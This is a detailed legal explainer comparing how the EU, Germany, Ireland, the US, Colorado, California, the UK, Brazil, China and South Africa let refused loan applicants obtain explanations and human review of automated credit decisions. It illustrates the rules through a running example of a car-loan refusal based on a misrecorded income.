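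The largest exclusion is for mortgages and other loans for buying land or buildings, which a 2014 directive governs. That directive requires a lender that refuses a mortgage to inform the applicant without delay and to say, where applicable, that the decision was based on automated processing, but it contains no equivalent of the new right to a review. This is strange, because being refused a mortgage usually matters far more than being refused credit for a sofa. The new directive does cover unsecured loans for renovating a home, even above €100,000.

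Mortgage applicants more often deal with a person from the start, which reduces the problem. But it also makes Article 22 less likely to apply, since a decision with real human involvement isn't solely automated. Someone whose mortgage adviser defers to a mistaken computer rating could therefore have fewer rights than someone refused a €200 loan by a website.

The directive also excludes business credit, because it protects only consumers. The GDPR protects individuals, even when they borrow for business, but not companies. A plumber who trades under his own name can therefore use Article 22 if software alone refuses him a loan for a van, but he generally can't if he has set up a limited company and the company applies.

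### How Germany and Ireland have applied it

Governments can't weaken the directive's common rules, but they can extend similar protection to loans it leaves out. They also have to fit the rules into their existing laws. Germany spread them over several statutes, with effect from 20 November 2026. The *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) puts the duty to report a refusal without delay into the German Civil Code.

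Under the new section 30(6) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, borrowers whose credit assessment relies on automated processing can demand that a person intervene, and that the lender explain the logic in understandable terms and review the decision, according to the German business publication Mittelstandcafe (2026). A lender that refuses someone because of a credit agency's report must also name the database and the kinds of data it consulted.

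Germany used the same law to replace its old provision on scoring. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) adds a section 37a that covers both creating and using a score, which addresses the Wiesbaden court's objection. The section conditionally allows automated decisions based on scores. Nobody may build such a score from a person's age, gender, name or address, from social networks, or from payments into and out of their bank account. Any other data used must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method.

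If this law had applied in Finland in 2015, the company could not have given the applicant a lower score for his age, gender or address. His mother tongue isn't on the list, though anti-discrimination laws might have covered it.

People can also demand to know which of their data and which criteria went into a score, how the most influential criteria were weighted, how informative the score is and who received it. This is much more than the broad outline SCHUFA gave OQ.

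Under section 37a(5), a person can contest a decision based on a score, state their point of view and obtain a "decision by a natural person" ("Entscheidung einer natürlichen Person"). The European texts provide for an intervention or a review, which a lender might satisfy by having an employee look at the file and write back. The German wording requires a human being to decide. It also applies to scores used for any contract with an individual, not only consumer loans. On its face, it would cover a mortgage applicant or the plumber with his van.

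Section 37a wouldn't cover Ruth, because her lender refused her over a fixed limit on payments relative to income, and that ratio isn't a prediction of her behaviour. She would have to rely on section 30(6) and Article 22. It is also unclear how far section 37a restricts banks' own scorecards, and Mittelstandcafe advises each bank to check its models.

The new German rules also bar lenders from tying the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness, including reviewers, to the number or share of applications they approve, according to Mittelstandcafe. This removes one reason to approve bad loans, though a reviewer may still have other reasons to side with the system. In October 2026 BaFin, the German financial supervisor, was consulting on a regulation about the expertise such staff must have. The regulation had not been issued by mid-November, a few days before the right to a review took effect.

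Ireland implemented the directive through a single set of regulations, S.I. No. 571 of 2026, which began to apply on the same day. They sit alongside the Consumer Credit Act 1995 and modify parts of it, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). Lenders must tell consumers about their rights over automated processing, and consumers can request human intervention in certain circumstances. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rules on consumer credit and distance marketing*, a law firm's summary, describes the new requirement as an "optional human review" of any adverse automated decision. The applicant chooses whether to request the review, and the lender must provide it if asked.

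Ireland's new rules on selling financial services at a distance use a similar phrase. Matheson's *Ireland's new distance financial services rules* says that a customer using a trader's online interface can obtain human intervention before the contract binds them. This right accompanies the trader's duty to explain the contract. It lets the customer reach a person instead of a chatbot, but doesn't entitle them to have a refusal reconsidered.

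Small businesses in Ireland have one advantage over consumers: their reviewer is independent of the lender, which neither the GDPR nor the consumer credit directive requires. Under the Credit Review Act 2026, a public Credit Review Service examines refusals by the lenders it covers. McCann FitzGerald's *Credit Review Act 2026 Commenced* says that the Service assesses the business case and the borrower's creditworthiness, and either upholds the refusal or recommends that the lender provide the credit. The lender can ignore the recommendation, but has to give its reasons.

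### What the AI Act will add

The laws discussed so far give rights to applicants, while the AI Act mostly places duties on the companies that build AI systems and on those that use them, which it calls deployers. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output in a particular case. A system that closed refused applications and gave staff no way to reopen them would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

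Article 26 requires the lender using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The lender must also monitor how the system performs, make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them. The explicit reference to authority is the most useful part of the article, because Article 22 of the GDPR and the consumer credit directive don't include one.

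Under Article 86, people can obtain an explanation when the deployer of a high-risk system uses its output to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if an employee made the final decision. It doesn't include a review, and it applies only where other European law doesn't already grant the same right. It therefore adds little for consumers applying for ordinary loans, but more for mortgage applicants, since it would cover cases where an adviser relied on an AI rating.

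These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the Union postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the affected uses. The new date for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring is 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates* (2026). Germany has already passed a law, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), under which BaFin will supervise the AI that banks and other BaFin-supervised firms use in their regulated business.

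Because of the delay, there is a period of just over a year when consumers can demand a review but the AI Act does not yet require lenders to give the reviewer a system they can understand and overrule. Lenders whose software was not built to let people question its decisions are the most likely to do badly in that year.

Some lending software will stay outside the AI Act even after 2027. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude those that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The 15% limit that stopped Ruth is such a rule, and the German systems with the coloured lights also run on fixed rules. The consumer credit directive is broader on this point because it refers to automated processing of any kind.

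### The proposal to loosen Article 22

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the AI changes, including the postponement, as one part of a package that the European Commission, which drafts the Union's laws, published on 19 November 2025. Another part would amend the GDPR, including Article 22.

The Commission wanted the article to list the situations in which a company may use solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It also wanted to clarify that a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the same decision. Ruth's lender would then have won the argument about whether it needs to leave car loans to software.

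The case for the change is that lenders can't be sure what the present wording allows. A person could make almost any credit decision at some cost, so a strict reading of "necessary" might forbid instant online loans that many customers want. The case against it is that the uncertainty helps applicants somewhat, because a lender that can't be sure its automation is lawful has a reason to keep people involved. The safeguards would have remained either way, and they matter more for Ruth than the exception does.

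The Council, which represents the national governments, removed the change from its compromise text. Both the Council and the European Parliament must agree to any change to the GDPR, so the Commission's wording can now return only if the Council accepts it. Article 22 meanwhile remains unchanged, and the German scoring law that took effect in November 2026 still refers to Article 22's original list of exceptions.

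### One refusal under three kinds of loan

Ruth's German lender should now send her a refusal that mentions the automated processing, her right to have a person assess the application, and how to contest the result. She asks for an explanation, learns that the lender recorded her income as €1,950, and sends three months of payslips. A reviewer sees that the payment is well within the limit for her usual pay and has grounds to approve the loan. If the lender refuses again, she can complain that it reviewed her case badly, but she can't demand the money.

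Suppose the same error had led a lender to refuse Ruth a mortgage. If software alone made the decision, she could still use Article 22. If an adviser had looked at the file and followed the system's recommendation, she would have no right to a review under the consumer credit directive, and section 37a wouldn't help because no score was involved. She could ask for her data and find the wrong income, but she would get a new assessment only if the adviser was willing to start again.

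If she wanted the pickup for a repair business, she would keep her rights under the GDPR only if she applied as a sole trader. If she applied through a limited company, she would have to persuade the bank to review the decision, unless the company were based in Ireland.

| What the applicant can claim | Consumer loan up to €100,000 | Mortgage | Business loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the refusal involved automated processing | Yes, with details of how to contest it | Yes, but the 2014 directive requires no details of how to contest it | Not under the credit directives |
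| Human intervention and an explanation when software alone decided (GDPR) | Yes | Yes | Sole traders yes, companies no |
| Explanation and review when software only assisted (Directive 2023/2225) | Yes | No | No |
| Decision by a person when a score was the basis (German section 37a) | Yes | Yes, on its wording | Sole traders yes, on its wording; companies no |
| Outside review of the refusal (Irish Credit Review Service) | No | No | Small and medium-sized businesses, at the lenders covered |
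| Explanation of the AI system's role (AI Act, from 2 December 2027) | Only where other EU law gives no such right | Yes, on the same condition | Sole traders on the same condition, companies no |
| The loan itself, if the review goes well | No | No | No |

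## What must lenders in the United States provide?

Federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan and credit bureaus to investigate errors that people report in their files, but it gives refused borrowers no general right to have a person review the decision. Congress created both duties in the 1970s, when loan officers made most lending decisions, and both apply whether a person or software refuses the loan. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will let many refused applicants ask for a human review. California will have a similar rule from the same date, but it will cover few consumer loans.

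The closest thing to a federal right of appeal covers homeowners who have fallen behind on a mortgage. Under Regulation X, the federal rules on mortgage servicing, a homeowner can usually appeal if a large servicer refuses a loan modification, and staff who didn't make the original decision must evaluate the appeal. The right took effect in January 2014, nearly four years after the Wells Fargo tool started overstating attorneys' fees, but the error still continued for another four years.

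Under a narrower rule in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that considers credit history must also consider, if the applicant asks, information suggesting that the history is misleading. Someone who missed payments during a long hospital stay could use this rule. It doesn't require a person to review the information, and it doesn't cover income, so it doesn't help Ruth.

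### The reasons for a refusal

Suppose Ruth's American lender sends her this letter:

> We cannot approve your application for a $24,000 loan. The principal reason is that your income is insufficient for the amount of credit you requested. We obtained a credit report about you from TransUnion, which did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You may obtain a free copy of the report from TransUnion within 60 days, and you may dispute any inaccurate information in it.

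The first paragraph is an adverse action notice, the statement of reasons that ECOA and Regulation B require after a refusal or similar decision. The second meets a separate requirement of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). Ruth's lender may not have had to include the second paragraph, because her credit report didn't contribute to the refusal, but lenders often use one form for both.

The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can leave out the reasons if it tells her that she may ask for them within 60 days, and it has 30 days to answer her request. An applicant who asks on the last day could wait four months to learn why the lender refused her.

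The reasons must be specific and the ones that led to the decision. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. If a single factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor, so Ruth's lender has to mention her income or the size of the payment relative to it.

But the official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and the lender needn't state the figure it used. Ruth could easily conclude from the letter that this lender wants its customers to earn more. The kind of explanation that European courts now expect would have shown her the $1,950. An American lender is free to add the figure, and doing so would cost almost nothing.

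If Ruth works out what happened, she can phone the lender and offer her payslips. The lender may well listen, since it wants good customers, but it doesn't have to reopen the file. Her most reliable option is to apply again with the correct income, because the lender must then make a new decision and notify her of it. The software would probably approve her this time, without anyone having reviewed the first refusal. Reapplying would put another credit enquiry on her record, and somebody else might buy the pickup while she waits.

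When a dealer sends an application to several lenders and the buyer accepts credit from one of them, Regulation B doesn't require the others to notify the buyer. If Ruth had taken a more expensive loan from another lender, she might never have learned about the first lender's refusal or the incorrect income figure behind it.

A lender doesn't owe an applicant an adverse action notice if she accepts worse terms than she asked for. A lender that uses credit reports to set its prices must generally give borrowers on materially worse terms a separate notice or show them their credit scores. Neither that notice nor the scores would reveal a price gap like the one Coots and colleagues found.

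The duty to give reasons covers more kinds of loan than the European right to a review. It applies to mortgages and to business credit, with looser rules for larger businesses. A plumber who borrows through a limited company can therefore find out why an American lender refused him, but he can't require the lender to reconsider.

### Errors in a credit report

The second paragraph of Ruth's letter refers her to TransUnion, which can't help her because its report on her is correct. The mistake is in the application the finance agent submitted.

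Suppose instead that the lender had refused Ruth because her credit report wrongly showed two missed payments on a store card. She could order the free copy of her report, find the entry and dispute it. Under the FCRA, the bureau would have to pass the dispute to the store within five business days and finish its investigation within 30 days, or 45 in some cases. It would then have to correct or delete the entry if it was inaccurate or the bureau couldn't verify it. The bureau would therefore have to delete the entry if the store didn't answer. If the bureau sided with the store, Ruth could add a short statement to her file.

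The value of this right depends on the quality of the investigation. The CFPB found that Equifax accepted the supplier's reply without review in the vast majority of cases, so if a store repeated its error, Equifax would usually have accepted it.

If Ruth wins the dispute, she can ask the bureau to notify every lender that obtained her report in the previous six months. Her lender would then know that it had refused her because of a false entry, but it would have no duty to reconsider, so she would have to apply again.

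Either law can help an applicant discover or correct a fact. The decision itself stays with the lender, which can ignore the correction.

### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

Giving specific reasons is harder when a model combines hundreds of variables in ways its own developers struggle to describe. The CFPB addressed this in two circulars, which are statements of how it reads the law. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB warned in circular 2022-03 that a lender can't excuse a breach of ECOA by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. Regulation B includes a sample form that lists common reasons for refusal, and in circular 2023-03 the CFPB warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the list when the real one was something else. If a card company cut someone's limit because of where they shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would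 probably be too vague.

The CFPB (2025) withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, puts the total at 67 (NCLC, 2025). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* also lists circular 2022-07, on what counts as a reasonable investigation of a disputed credit report.

The withdrawals didn't change what lenders must provide to applicants, because the circulars only interpreted duties that come from ECOA, the FCRA and their regulations. A lender whose staff can't find out why the model rejected an application still can't send a lawful notice. NCLC explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. But courts don't have to follow them, and lenders may reasonably suspect that a regulator that has withdrawn its interpretation of the law will be reluctant to enforce it.

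### Colorado's right to a human review

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have let people appeal an adverse decision and, where technically feasible, have a person review it. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Colorado applicants refused before that date have only the federal rights.

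Colorado's new AI law is narrower than the one it replaced. The law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements the legislature dropped, including the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the annual impact assessments. The new law still requires human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The law defines that review in more detail than the European rules on credit do. The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the relevant primary evidence available and not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. The analysts at American car lenders who don't see all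 the system's factors might not meet this last condition, even though they can decide cases.

If Ruth lived in Colorado, her lender would have 30 days to send her a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it, with instructions for using her rights. The lender could use its federal notice for this if it added the missing information. Ruth could ask for the data behind the decision, find the $1,950 and have it corrected. A reviewer would then have to look at her payslips, which are primary evidence, and decide again. She couldn't demand that the lender correct a score, because the law exempts opinions, predictions and scores.

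The lender may have grounds to argue that the law doesn't apply. The law covers a decision only if the software's output "materially influenced" it, and lenders disagree with consumer groups about what that means. In its comments on the draft rules, the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, argued that a model's score is often one input among documented policy rules, and that regulators shouldn't treat the score as material where independent factors drove the decision (AFSA, 2026). Ruth's lender could try this argument, since she passed on her score and failed on the 15% rule. It probably shouldn't succeed, because software applied the rule to her personal data and produced the refusal, and the law's definition of automated technology isn't limited to scores or machine learning.

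The lender could also claim that a review isn't commercially reasonable. Colorado adopted its detailed rules on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the relevant factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified personnel. A company that declines to review must support its decision with specific evidence. Half an hour of a reviewer's time is a weak reason not to review a decision on a $24,000 loan. The personnel factor is more worrying, because a lender that has dismissed its loan officers could cite their absence as a reason to review nothing. Colorado should reject that argument when the lender created the shortage.

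Enforcement is the weakest part of Colorado's law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before it can act. Ruth could sue under federal law over a missing statement of reasons, but she could not sue under Colorado's law over a missing review. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises this and the many exemptions for industries likely to use the technology.

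Even the attorney general can't enforce the law yet, because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to block it. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to request an injunction, and a court order bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Lenders must still comply from 1 January, though the law may not be enforceable at first.

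### California's opt-out, and why it misses most loans

California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decision-making technology that also apply from 1 January 2027. They treat providing or denying a loan as a significant decision. A business that uses the technology for such a decision must tell consumers beforehand, let them opt out, and decide the case another way for those who do.

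A lender doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a person. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider what the applicant submits and have the authority to overturn the decision. Both options require someone who can decide a loan application, but appeals are much cheaper for the lender because that person handles only refused applicants who appeal, whereas any applicant could opt out.

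The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Mondaq's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) explains that California excludes systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review, while Colorado has no such blanket exclusion. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, California's approach therefore gives lenders an odd incentive to add a human reviewer, but that reviewer must understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the power to change the decision.

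These details won't matter for most borrowers, because the rules implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, which exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The federal law governs how financial companies handle information about people who seek loans for personal, family or household purposes, so California's rules wouldn't apply to Ruth's application for a pickup loan. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, also notes that the scope of the underlying privacy law may exclude many automated systems.

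Business loans to individuals are a possible exception, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act doesn't cover credit for business purposes. A self-employed plumber in California could then have a right to opt out or appeal when he borrows for his work van that he lacks when he borrows for the family car. This result, which is probably unintended, is the reverse of the position in Europe, where consumers have the stronger rights.

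Colorado has no comparable exemption for lenders' data. Its law says only that nobody has to disclose information if doing so would violate the federal act. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that financial firms complained at an October 2026 hearing that the state's rules could duplicate or conflict with their duties under ECOA and the FCRA. The complaint about duplication is fair for the notices but not for the human review, because federal law has no equivalent requirement.

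### Looking for faults across many loans

American law has traditionally used the doctrine of disparate impact to address faults that a reviewer cannot detect from any single loan file, such as a model that overcharges women. Under this doctrine, a lender may be liable for a practice that hurts one group more than others without an adequate business reason, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate.

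The CFPB removed the doctrine from Regulation B in a rule published on 22 April 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. It does not change the duty to give reasons. A separate 2026 change to Regulation B concerns the data lenders collect on small-business loans, and lenders have until January 2028 to comply.

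Under the revised wording, quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), ECOA prohibits neutral criteria only if they serve as proxies for protected characteristics and someone designed or applied them with that intention. The platform that seemed to overcharge women would face little legal risk under this version, since nothing suggests that its managers meant to do so.

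The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and two lawsuits are challenging it. *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the first, filed in May, didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Lenders must follow the revised regulation unless a court sets it aside. But whether ECOA covers disparate impact isn't settled, because a regulation can't change the statute, and courts have consistently read the statute as covering it.

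That observation about the courts comes from *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders check their models for discrimination. All the interviewees at lenders covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team, and almost all believed that they had to test their models.

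Lenders did this work mostly because they feared examinations. One lender's lawyer told the researchers that the lender spent more time worrying about regulators than about lawsuits, and documented its search for fairer models mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. Financial regulators can send examiners into a lender to look for discrimination without waiting for a complaint, while the federal agency that polices employment discrimination depends almost entirely on complaints. Examiners can therefore help people who would never appeal, including those who don't know that anything is wrong.

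Lenders also tended to test only for what examiners checked. One engineer said firms mostly tested for race and sex, although the law protects other groups, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Few firms had a clear standard for how much accuracy to give up for a fairer model. Some modellers rejected any alternative that scored below 0.5 on a common measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, even one that scored 0.49. Executives could overrule the fair lending team and accept the legal risk.

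The people who built the models often couldn't see the results of the discrimination tests. Lenders kept racial and other demographic data from them because they feared that using it would itself count as discrimination. One engineer said developers were told only to change the model, without learning what was wrong with it. Developers could therefore change the model but lacked the information they needed to do it well.

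The study is good evidence about why lenders test, because people in very different jobs gave similar accounts. It doesn't measure whether examinations made lending fairer. The researchers found many participants through their own professional contacts, and people who work in compliance have some reason to stress how much regulators matter. The interviews took place before the CFPB finished changing Regulation B. They suggest that if examiners stop asking about disparate impact, many lenders will do less testing, though some may continue because of state law and the risk of lawsuits.

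### The Earnest settlement

States can also act against lenders on their own. In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used AI models to assess applications. The state alleged that the company hadn't tested its models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate at the college an applicant had attended, which the state said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The company also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

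Massachusetts alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its own staff. If so, an underwriter's arbitrary decisions could harm applicants years after the underwriter had stopped reviewing files, and no override would appear in the record. The state also alleged that the company's adverse action notices gave inaccurate reasons, which would have left rejected applicants trying to fix the wrong problem.

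The settlement requires Earnest to adopt written policies, fair lending tests, internal controls and risk assessments for its models, and to report to the attorney general on its compliance. The case is weak evidence of what Earnest did, because no court tested the allegations, but it is better evidence of what a state can demand. Massachusetts acted under its own consumer protection law, which the CFPB can't amend.

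## What do the United Kingdom and other countries require?

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the European Union, and has since rewritten that article. British lenders may now let software refuse most applicants without qualifying for one of the old exceptions, but they must still explain the decision and have a person review it on request. Brazil, China, South Africa and South Korea also regulate automated credit decisions. Their rules differ most on whether a person must take part in the review.

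### From a ban to safeguards

The old British text, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces, had the same ban and exceptions as the European article. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the regulator summarises the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". She adds that the new rules aren't retroactive.

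Suppose Ruth lives in Leeds and wants a £24,000 car loan. Her lender no longer has to show that using software alone to decide car loans is necessary for the contract. The stalled European proposal to loosen Article 22 would have relaxed the rules less.

The ban still applies in part to special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. Software can't make a significant decision based even partly on such data unless the applicant has explicitly consented, or the lender can show both a contractual or legal ground and a substantial public interest. A lender that scores bank transactions could trigger this rule by accident, because payments to a clinic or a church reveal information about health or religion.

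According to a critical briefing to the committee that examined the bill, published by UK Parliament, the change removed an existing right for all decisions that don't use special category data. That is correct, but Ruth loses less than this suggests, because she wants the lender to correct its refusal, and the old article's ban wouldn't have given her that either.

### When a person's involvement counts

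The safeguards apply only to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", and the Act doesn't define "meaningful". It only requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person).

The details come from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. It became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026 with the same functions, as ICO (2026) announced, and still uses its old initials. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of 31 March, the person involved should review the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. They should also understand the system's logic and limitations and consider the data behind the decision. Checking a sample isn't enough,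 because the other decisions go out unchecked. Building the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement, so Ruth's refusal isn't a human decision just because the finance agent copied her payslip.

The draft may still let Ruth's lender avoid the requirements. The ICO thinks a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it just applies a rule that a person has already set. Its example is a business that accepts only certain payment cards. The lender could say that its managers made the decision when they set the 15% limit, and that the software only did the calculation.

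This argument should probably fail, because the limit tests what Ruth can afford and the same draft lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant effect. The argument does have some force, since dividing a payment by an income is not really a judgement of character. But if it succeeded, applicants who failed a fixed rule would have none of the safeguards given to those who failed a score. The ICO could settle the matter by adding a lending example to the final version.

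With Parliament's approval, ministers can also declare that particular kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. They can add to the safeguards but can't amend the article that contains them. However, if they declared that an employee's click on a green or red light was meaningful, the safeguards would remain in the Act but would no longer apply to those decisions.

AI agents raise another difficulty because they split a decision into many steps. The ICO asked for evidence on them in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, and human input at one point won't necessarily be enough. For example, an employee who helped an agent read a blurred payslip probably wouldn't be meaningfully involved in the refusal that followed.

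### What a refused borrower can ask for

Article 22C requires the lender to give the applicant information about the decision and to enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also in draft, requires information about the individual outcome, not just a general account of how the system works. A loan applicant might need to know what data the lender used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it found. The period would help Ruth most, but her lender may have recorded £1,950 without the dates it covers, and then it couldn't tell her. This is a good reason to include the dates on the application form.

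An applicant makes representations by giving her side and adding information the lender missed, such as her three payslips. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the reviewer should have the authority to change the result, the training to understand the system, and access to the original data, and should consider the applicant's new evidence. The Act doesn't mention the reviewer's authority, so that requirement comes only from guidance, and the ICO mostly words it as something a lender "should" do.

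The right to contest adds little to the other safeguards, and the ICO accepts that people may in practice use them all at once. The time limits for answering a request are the same as under the EU GDPR.

The ICO also advises organisations to check the results of these reviews for signs of a fault in the system.

British borrowers now have weaker rights than European ones when an employee genuinely considers the application with the help of a score. Articles 22A to 22D don't apply in that case, but the European consumer credit directive still entitles the applicant to a review.

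Lenders are still working from the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* expected final guidance in the summer. The ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in development, later gave winter 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as "forthcoming". The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the previous version remains available in the meantime. Regulations made in 2026 also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Mondaq expects the code in 2027 and says courts will have to take it into account.

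### Complaining to the regulator or the ombudsman

If the lender ignores Ruth's request, she can complain to the lender under a statutory procedure for data protection complaints, and then to the ICO. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* gives 19 June 2026 as the procedure's start date. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine may influence lenders, but it is unlikely to help Ruth get her pickup. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and compared its new way of sorting them to a "digital bin". Lending is also not among the priority areas for AI that Mondaq lists.

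The Financial Ombudsman Service is probably more useful to Ruth. It settles disputes between financial firms and their customers, who pay nothing. She must first complain to the lender, which normally has eight weeks to reply. If she is unhappy with its final answer, she has six months to go to the ombudsman, who decides what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". The decision binds the lender if she accepts it.

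An ombudsman won't usually tell a lender whom to lend to, since that is a commercial judgement, but can examine whether the lender treated the application fairly. Ruth has a strong case because the lender relied on half a month's pay and wouldn't look at the correction. She might get a fresh assessment or compensation, but probably not the loan, and almost certainly not before someone else buys the truck.

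Unlike Article 22C, this route applies whether or not software made the decision alone, so it also covers decisions by an employee who followed a coloured light. Small businesses can use it too, including many limited companies, which have no rights under data protection law.

### Brazil's review without a reviewer

Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018 originally let people request a review "by a natural person" ("por pessoa natural") of decisions made solely by automated processing, including decisions that define their credit profile. A provisional measure, a kind of presidential decree, removed those words that December, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore the human review requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the new paragraph and Congress did not override him. Article 20 now gives people the right to request "the review of decisions" ("a revisão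 de decisões"), and a lender can use software for the review.

In the veto message, the president argued that human review of any automated decision would wreck the business models of many start-ups, interfere with credit risk analysis and reduce the supply of credit. This worry was reasonable for very small loans but overstated for larger ones, because only applicants who asked would have received a review, and the vetoed paragraph would have let the regulator take account of a company's size.

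A review by software can still correct some mistakes. The lender must provide "clear and adequate" information about its criteria and procedures on request, subject to trade secrets. If that information helps Ruth discover that the lender used the wrong income, and the lender corrects it, the same software will approve her. A software review wouldn't help the German customer with the severance payment, whose data were already accurate.

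### China's right to refuse

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers automated decisions with a major influence on a person's rights and interests. The person may ask for an explanation and has "the right to refuse" a decision made "solely through automated decision-making". The law's definition of automated decision-making includes assessing someone's credit status.

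The article doesn't specify what the lender must do after an applicant objects. The natural reading is that a person must then decide, but the lender might claim that it can decline to continue. The article also doesn't specify who that person should be or whether they must look at new evidence. If the lender refuses, the applicant can sue, but that is slow for someone seeking a loan.

China's 2020 rules on internet lending also require banks to supplement automatic approval by risk models with manual review, and to define what triggers it. This duty doesn't depend on the applicant. The bank chooses the triggers for referral, so Ruth's clear but mistaken figures might not lead to a review.

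Article 24 also forbids unreasonable differences in price between customers, though a borrower would rarely be able to spot one.

### South Africa's chance to make representations

Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act bans significant decisions based solely on automated profiling, including profiling of "credit worthiness". There is an exception for contracts, but a lender that refuses an applicant can use that exception only if it takes "appropriate measures" to protect her interests. These must include "an opportunity for a data subject to make representations" and enough information about the "underlying logic" for her to make them.

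The lender therefore hasn't told Ruth enough if she can't work out what to argue. A separate law, the National Credit Act, requires lenders to give consumers the "dominant reason" for a refusal in writing if they ask. But section 71 doesn't require a person to read what Ruth sends. A lender might comply by putting the new figures through its software, though it would hardly have given her an opportunity to argue her case if it discarded her payslips.

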